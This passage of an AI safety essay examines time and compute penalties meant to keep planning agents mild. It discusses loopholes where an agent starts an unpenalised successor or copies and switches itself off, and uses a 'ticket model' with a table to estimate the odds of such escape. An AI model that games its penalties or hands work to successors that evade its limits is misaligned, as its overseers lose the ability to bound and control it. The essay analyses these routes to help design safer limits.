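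Linsefors wanted her time penalty to use real physical time instead of clock ticks or computing operations. Her intuition was that penalizing thinking and acting together would leave fewer loopholes, and in particular that the penalty would still apply when an agent delegated its work. The penalty would include the time the van's planner spends waiting for a mapping service. If the search takes 101 nights, it would count all of them, even though the planner makes only one evaluation each night.

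But the penalty on physical time doesn't count work done in parallel. With 101 copies, the same search takes one night, and they count as a single run. Physical time can also overstate the work, because it can include pauses in the infrastructure. For that reason, *The Default Trap* (2026), a study of how AI agents use plans, compares tool calls and tokens instead. It keeps separate totals for the agent, for a model that plays the user, and for the calls that prepare and review plans. Those totals would show where the work happened, but a cap on the agent's tokens alone would miss the rest.

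A reader of Linsefors's proposal objected that an agent could create a successor and switch itself off early. Suppose the score at time T is the probability that all five parcels will eventually arrive. With a penalty of 0.001 per minute, an agent that starts a reliable successor in one minute and then stops scores almost 0.999, compared with 0.90 for taking the usual route itself. It gets this score no matter how long the successor runs or how hard it optimizes.

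The reader suggested rewarding only past achievements. If the score is 1 when all the parcels have already arrived and 0 otherwise, stopping after one minute scores −0.001. To do better, the agent would have to wait for its successor to finish, and the time it waited would be deducted from its score. The budget would then count the time the successor takes, but a successor that finishes sooner by using 1,000 machines would still improve the score.

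Other readers suggested broader measures. One idea was to count the size of a region of space and time against the budget, perhaps measured by the total computation inside it, although that might be hard to define. A reader of Kinniment's post proposed counting negentropy, roughly the capacity to do useful physical work, and thought this would make a system "genuinely bounded". However, *The subagent problem is really hard* argues that limits on energy have the same gap as limits on cycles. Both views can be right, because a limit can be part of the hardware or part of an agent's goal. A fuse on a building's power supply limits every copy inside, whatever their goals, but has no effect on computers elsewhere. A goal of using little energy restrains only the agent that has it.

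### One chance in 2,000

Kinniment expects any practical penalty on thinking to have loopholes, but argues that a flawed penalty could still help keep the agent from exploiting them. Until the agent delegates, the penalty applies to all its thinking, so it takes the first plan that is good enough. Delegating would score extremely well because it avoids the penalty, but if many ordinary plans are also good enough, the agent will probably find one of those first and stop. When a reader objected that an agent could build a copy of itself without the penalty, Kinniment replied that her argument addressed this kind of gaming.

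The ticket model gives some idea of the numbers. Suppose one plan in 10,000 moves the agent's thinking elsewhere, and such a plan is always good enough. At a price of 0.02 per ticket, the agent accepts any plan in the top fifth, so it picks an escaping plan with probability (1/10,000)/(1/5), or one in 2,000. A maximizer that examined every plan would pick one on its first decision. If the chance of escape per decision is p, the chance of at least one escape in n decisions is

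1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Price per ticket | Plans the agent accepts | Chance of escape per decision | Within 100 decisions | Within 1,000 | Within 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | Top half | 1 in 5,000 | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.02 | Top fifth | 1 in 2,000 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.00005 | Top 1% | 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A larger penalty makes escape rarer, as Kinniment argues, but she points out that if the chance per step stays constant, the probability of eventual escape approaches 1. An agent that has fully escaped the penalty no longer has a reason to be mild and goes back to maximizing. She concludes that safety would require a very low chance per step, a limited number of steps or some additional technique. To keep the total risk below 1% over 10,000 decisions, the chance per decision would have to be about one in a million. No penalty can achieve that here, because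 even an agent that always took the first plan it drew would have a one in 10,000 chance of escaping at each decision.

The chance of escape may also rise over time. Kinniment warns that a partial escape lowers the price of thinking, which leads to more search and makes further escape more likely. In the ticket model, halving the price multiplies the chance of escape by about 1.4. Starting from a price of 0.02, ten halvings would raise that chance from one in 2,000 to about one in 63. The agent could then seem mild for a long time before its behaviour suddenly changed.

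These numbers apply when the agent draws plans at random and delegating is rare. A guided search might find delegation quickly, since moving even a little of the work elsewhere lowers the penalty. An agent that routinely starts helpers, as in Anthropic's research system, would consider delegating among its first plans. A designer could restart the agent after every 100 decisions to undo any changes it had made to itself, but this would not stop a successor already running on another machine.
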